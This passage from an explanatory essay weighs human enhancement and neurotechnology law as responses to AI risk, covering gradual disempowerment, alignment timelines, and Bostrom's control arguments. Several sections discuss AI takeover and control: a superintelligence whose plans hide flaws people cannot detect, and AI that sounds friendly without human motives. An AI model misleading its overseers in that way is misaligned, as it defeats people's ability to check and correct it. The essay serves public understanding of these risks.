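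*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to present institutions and ordinary AI. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they needed people. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumers, who mostly earn their money by working, account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI replaced all these people, institutions could keep growing while doing less for human welfare.

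Automated firms could take over much of the market without anyone planning it. Suppose firms that keep people in every important decision grow by 5% a year, while firms that have removed them start with 1% of the market and grow by 10% a year. The automated firms would have half the market after about 99 years, or after about 13 if they grew by 50% a year. The shift could happen faster if people expect it, because those who think a machine will soon do a job have less reason to train for it.

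Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of this loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people might still be rich, living on investments or state payments, but they would have little influence over what the economy produced. In *absolute disempowerment*, they could no longer meet their basic needs, because AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy. State payments might prevent poverty, but people would then rely on a government that no longer needed them. This danger already exists in oil-rich states, where a government funded by oil revenue has less need of its citizens' consent.

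A supporter of merger can answer that this is a reason to merge, because companies and governments will go on needing enhanced people if they stay productive. That answer works only until a company can get the same result faster without the human brain. The company then faces the same choice about whether to replace its merged workers as it does about its ordinary ones. Alignment would not remove this pressure either. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people could lose control even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

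Kulveit and colleagues' proposals include compulsory human oversight of important decisions, taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that represent people's interests at machine speed. A delegate would offer much of what people want from a merger without altering their brains, though it would need alignment just as much. Oversight and taxes would work best if many countries adopted them, because a country that acted alone in giving up the profits of automation might fall behind the others. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

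It is still a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted AI progress. Governments have interrupted profitable technologies before, and customers may keep paying for teachers, musicians or judges because they are human. This preference could keep some jobs for people, but it would do little for an engineer with an implant, because customers care only that the bridge is safe.

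### What the law covers

UNESCO's member states adopted the first global standard for neurotechnology in November 2025. The Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology asks governments to make workplace use strictly voluntary, with informed consent and the right to withdraw at any time. It also asks them to stop employers from collecting neural data outside working hours or for purposes workers haven't agreed to, keep performance-enhancing devices away from healthy children, and make sure that enhancement policies don't worsen inequality. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* adds that governments should ban direct or indirect pressure to use neurotechnological enhancement and decide which kinds of enhancement are unacceptable.

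The Recommendation is not legally binding, but according to Inside Privacy it could become a starting point for binding law, as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI partly inspired the European Union's AI Act. Yehangane notes in *UNESCO protects the last frontier* that it also follows earlier guidelines from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Some national and state laws already go further in a narrower area.

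| Rule | Binding? | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2025 | No | Asks governments to protect neural data and ban pressure to enhance | Whether governments will act |
| Chile's constitution, amended in 2021 | Yes | Protects brain activity and information from it | Detailed rules, which ordinary laws must supply |
| Colorado's privacy law, extended in 2024 | Yes | Requires companies to get consent before using neural data | Neural data that nobody uses to identify a person |
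| California's privacy law, extended in 2024 | Yes | Lets people limit how companies use their neural data | Mental states that companies infer from other data |

Chile's Supreme Court applied the country's amendment in 2023, when it ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data that a headset had collected from a former senator.

The two American laws regulate information that leaves the brain, but not the signals that a device sends into it, which pose most of the danger of manipulation. UNESCO's rules are broader, covering nudging, marketing during sleep and inferences from data such as heart rate, but they focus on protecting users and their data. Ensuring that an AI connected to a brain has safe goals is a separate task. A medical regulator that approves an implant's surgery and electronics has not tested the goals of an AI that someone connects to it later.

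A ban on pressure to enhance would also be hard to enforce. An inspector could catch a manager who told workers to get implants, but the manager in the promotion example could promote whoever produced the most without knowing who had an implant.

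## Is human enhancement worth pursuing if it cannot keep pace?

Laws against pressure to enhance assume that people would enhance themselves to compete with one another or with machines. Yudkowsky and Soares think the race against machines is hopeless, but they still favor enhancement. On one page of *If Anyone Builds It*, they compare augmented people to cyborg horses but also write that "humanity should be augmenting humans". They hope that people somewhat cleverer than anyone alive could work out how to make a superintelligence safe before anybody builds one. Such people might also govern AI better. They wouldn't have to match a superintelligence to do either.

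### Why cleverer people might solve alignment

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the same online companion, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment looks solvable in principle but that today's researchers are nowhere near solving it. They add that being sure of a solution is poor evidence that it works. Alchemists were sure they could turn lead into gold, and humanity survived their mistakes because a failed experiment did little harm. A failed attempt to align a superintelligence might kill everyone, so somebody has to succeed without first learning from failures.

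A few people have managed something similar. Einstein worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks showed its effects. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't.

Many AI researchers would rather have AI solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem the best human researchers can't would already be smart enough to be dangerous. Developers couldn't train it on known solutions, because there are none, and they couldn't tell a sound proposal from one that only seemed sound.

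The value of enhancement depends heavily on whether they are right about that last point. Checking a mathematical proof is usually much easier than finding it. If alignment is like that, people of present ability could check an AI's work. If it is more like judging a long-range plan from someone far cleverer, they couldn't, and better judges would be very valuable.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

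In the 2008 chapter that compares upgrading people to enlarging a bird, Yudkowsky preferred to work on AI. He hoped researchers could learn to build AI with deliberately chosen, benevolent goals. He allowed that an easier and safer way of enhancing people might exist, and said he might switch jobs if it did.

By 2023 he had lost that hope for AI. In an interview the day after *Time* magazine published his call for a halt to large AI training runs, he said nobody would solve alignment in a few years. He hoped human enhancement would work instead, though he doubted there would be time for genetically engineered people. If he could write the law, it would exempt AI that worked only on biology and had not learned from internet text. He called enhancement one of several "Hail Mary passes", or desperate last attempts, and expected them all to come too late. Another was to put people in brain scanners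 and train them to notice when they were reasoning backwards from what they wanted to believe. He also mentioned running and upgrading emulated people, which he considered dangerous but less deadly than AI.

In 2025 he and Soares called enhancement the most promising of several things to try after a halt to AI development. They had spoken to biotechnology researchers who saw promising approaches, but were still very uncertain that the plan would work.

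Yudkowsky seems to have changed his mind more about alignment than about biological enhancement. He still expects AI to arrive first if work on both continues, as he did in 2008. If AI development were halted, enhancement would no longer have to keep pace with it, and a slow method could be good enough.

### Why seven standard deviations?

Benson-Tilsen's target is many people at 7 standard deviations (SDs) above average, a level he chose for its rarity. He thinks steering the creation of AGI will raise philosophical problems that the present population can't solve in the few decades available. About one person in a billion is 6 SDs above average, so roughly eight should be alive today. At 7 SDs it is one in a trillion, so the chance that even one is alive is about 1%. He stops at 7 because going further would add risk to the process that makes a human being, and he thinks it unnecessary.

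However, rarity doesn't measure the difficulty of alignment. People 5 SDs above the mean might be able to solve it, or even people at 9 SDs might fail. Nor could anyone confirm that a person had reached the target IQ of 205, because calibrating a test at that level requires people who have already reached it.

Benson-Tilsen estimated that strong germline methods would produce an average gain of about 3.3 SDs, but individual children would vary around that average. If the score explains 12% of the variance and everything else varies as it does now, the remaining spread would be √0.88, or about 0.94 SDs, and about one child in 25,000 would reach 7 SDs. A programme with 100,000 births would produce about four such children. Producing many would require larger gains or millions of births.

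### How long would AI have to wait?

Yudkowsky and Soares write that enhancement is "not a plan for how not to die in 2028 or 2032". A simple sum shows why. If a method needs *R* years of research, its first beneficiaries need *G* years to be born, grow up and train, and they then work on alignment for *W* years, the work is complete after

*R* + *G* + *W* years.

Starting in 2026, strong germline methods would produce results in 2067 if they required 10 years of research, 21 years from conception to adulthood, and 10 years of work. Another five years of training would move the date to 2072. Enhancing adults would avoid the 21-year wait, but the research might take longer because gene editors would have to be delivered safely to the brain. With 15 years of research and 10 of work, adult enhancement would produce results in 2051. These inputs are assumptions, and the adult figure is especially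 uncertain because no method yet exists.

AI forecasts vary enough to change the answer. The 2026 analysis of brain emulation implies that AGI will probably arrive between 2031 and 2036, and by 2046 at the latest. The older poll that Hsu used put human-level AI at 2050 and superhuman AI less than thirty years later. The table shows which kind of enhancement would help in time if each date were the deadline for solving alignment. The last row uses the slow end of Hsu's poll.

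| AI deadline without a pause | No pause | 2-year pause | 10-year pause | 20-year pause | 40-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | Neither | Neither | Neither | Adult | Both |
| 2036 | Neither | Neither | Neither | Adult | Both |
| 2046 | Neither | Neither | Adult | Adult | Both |
| 2050 | Neither | Adult | Adult | Both | Both |
| Late 2070s | Both | Both | Both | Both | Both |

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for an extra year or two. That might give researchers valuable time to test AI systems, but it changes only one cell in the table, where adult enhancement would otherwise miss the deadline by a year. With a 2031 deadline, germline enhancement would need a pause of 36 years, or 26 even if a strong method worked tomorrow.

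The boundaries are less sharp than the table suggests. Alignment might take two years of work or fifty, and partial progress could help. AI might also speed up the biological research before a halt. But Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even people much smarter than Einstein could solve alignment under the pressure of an arms race, so they don't want enhancement to run alongside AI development.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also concedes that governments can't monitor AI forever and that the world will need another way out. The two halves of the book's plan therefore depend on each other, because enhancement needs a long halt in AI development, and the halt can end safely only if something happens during it to make that possible.

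Waiting also carries risks. Bostrom distinguishes *state risks*, which grow for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, from *step risks*, which come from a particular transition. Nuclear war is mostly a state risk, while a rapid move to superintelligence may be a step risk. He thought a ten-year delay would add little state risk. If other catastrophes have a 0.1% chance of destroying civilisation each year, a 36-year pause adds about 3.5%. The pause would still be worthwhile if the extra preparation reduced the danger from AI by more than that.

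### Would cleverer people just build AI sooner?

A population with more geniuses would probably make faster progress in AI too. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argues that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that reduce danger, a principle that can be used to argue both for and against enhancement. According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's arguments, enhancement belongs in the first group because it is itself a path to superintelligence, and in the second because it could help people work out how to control one.

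Bostrom imagines a device that accelerates everything equally. It would change nothing important, since the same discoveries would come in the same order. Enhancement matters only if it speeds up some work more than other work. If it makes AI research *a* times as fast and control research *c* times as fast, the amount of control research finished when superintelligence arrives is multiplied by *c*/*a*. Making AI research 20% faster and control research 50% faster would mean 25% more control research is finished by then, while swapping the two figures would mean 20% less.

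He gives two reasons to expect *c* to be larger. Developers can improve AI by trial and error, but they can't practise on a superintelligence, so control depends more on foresight and on the best minds. Cleverer people would also be more likely to see that the problem needs attention. Enhancement would also make whoever was in charge when superintelligence arrived better at using the available solutions and improvising the rest. *Superintelligence 27* adds, in discussing brain emulation, that control is probably easier when the controllers are closer in ability to the AI.

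The first reason looks weaker than it did in 2014. AI research relies heavily on experiments, but so does much alignment research now, because researchers can study models companies have already built. AI companies can also offer exceptional people very high salaries. A halt would keep those people from building larger models, though some might find ways to build powerful AI with fewer chips, which would make the halt harder to enforce.

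Enhancement may help less with governing AI than with solving alignment. Bostrom imagines a new weapon that would give every later war a one-in-ten chance of ending civilisation. He thinks people might need time more than intelligence to prepare for it, as European countries needed centuries of war before they learned to live in peace. If international agreements on AI depend on the same slow growth of trust, cleverer negotiators can't speed it up much. Enhancement would help more with the technical parts of governance, such as detecting a secret training run.

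### Good judgement and good motives

Great intelligence doesn't guarantee good judgement. Isaac Newton, one of the finest scientific minds in history, spent decades on alchemy, which complicates any contrast between great scientists and alchemists. Von Neumann, whose intelligence Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced humans to exceed, favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that both men fell below the level they have in mind. But their claim that self-deception fades one or two steps higher is a guess about people who have never existed. Greater intelligence might instead make people better at defending their mistakes. An enhancement programme would therefore need to test judgement separately from intelligence, for instance by comparing people's confidence in their forecasts with the results.

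Yudkowsky and Soares have a better case on motives. Enhanced people would have ordinary human brains and emotions, whereas an AI that sounds friendly may not have anything like human motives. The enhanced people would only have to become clever enough to design a safe superintelligence, not become one themselves. This also answers much of Yudkowsky's 2008 warning about insanity, though it applies better to someone slightly smarter than Einstein than to someone 7 standard deviations above average.

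Yudkowsky and Soares still take the danger of a power grab seriously, but they think it is manageable if people start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence slowly and work in a well-designed institution. Bostrom describes such an institution for emulated people. A few members receive each upgrade first, and a panel of members who haven't had it studies them before anyone else gets it. The panel can exclude a corrupted member from important decisions. Because it might miss a subtle flaw or a member who hides their aims, Bostrom wants the testing to continue through many later upgrades.

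These safeguards fit adults much better than embryos. A programme could pick adult volunteers with long records of kindness, but an embryo has no record, and nobody can undo the choice of its genome once the child is born. Selecting embryos for kindness may also go wrong. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2023 that breeding for one trait changes others too, and that people nicer than anyone has ever been would lie outside the range that human psychology evolved to handle. A better safeguard is to wait until the children are adults and give power only to those who have earned trust.

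### Would money do more for today's researchers?

A donor with $100 million could pay 100 alignment researchers $250,000 a year for four years. The same money spent on germline methods would help nobody do alignment research until the late 2050s. Able people are not scarce either. If scores worldwide follow a normal distribution, about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and very few of them work on alignment.

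This objection succeeds if the work mainly needs more researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares think it needs minds that don't yet exist, and they point out that there is no guarantee humanity can solve every problem it faces. If they are right, hiring another thousand researchers might not help. Nobody can settle this in advance, but donors can be guided by when they expect superhuman AI. A donor who expects it by 2036, with no long pause, should fund present researchers, because no enhanced child would be old enough to help in time. Enhancement is a reasonable bet for a donor who expects decades of delay. It may also deserve support for its other benefits, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it is good in its own right.

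### Children who can't consent

Benson-Tilsen lists the baby's inability to consent as a drawback of germline engineering. He replies that scientists could also choose a genome likely to make the child exceptionally healthy and sane. No child consents to their genes, and parents make many other risky choices for them.

But these children would be part of an experiment, born partly because adults wanted a problem solved. A girl who grew up knowing that humanity was counting on her would hardly feel free to become a musician. A decent programme would have to let her, so it would need more children than the number of researchers it wanted. If one in ten chose the work, a team of 100 would require 1,000 births.

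An emergency does little to justify taking more risks with the children. If superhuman AI is close, they will arrive too late to help, and a halt in AI development long enough to make them useful would also leave time for animal studies and a small first group. Adult enhancement largely avoids the objection because volunteers can weigh the risks themselves, but its gains are likely to be smaller.

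### Using brain data to teach AI

Brain data could help align AI without anyone having to wait for children to grow up. Pugnet sees three uses for brain-computer interfaces: the brain could serve as a blueprint for an aligned AI, brain signals could teach AI what people intend and value, and a faster link could help people direct it. Pugnet calls this "alignment-by-integration" and expects methods that constrain AI from outside to work only for the next few years.

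The second use is the most practical. Developers already train chatbots partly by asking people which of two answers they prefer, and brain recordings might also detect unease that people's clicks don't show.

A crude version of the idea works. When someone sees a machine make a mistake, electrodes on the scalp can often detect a characteristic brain response, and researchers have used this response to correct a robot as it sorted objects. The signal showed only that the robot was wrong, which the person could have indicated more reliably by pressing a button. To be useful for alignment, brain data would have to reveal something about people's considered wishes that their words and choices don't.

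Even excellent recordings of Ruth's brain couldn't supply a judgement that she is unable to make, though they could help an AI learn what she wants. Suppose an AI shows her a 500-page plan for a safe superintelligence, and the plan contains a flaw she can't see. Her brain will register approval, because she approves. Yudkowsky and Soares want cleverer people to make such judgements.
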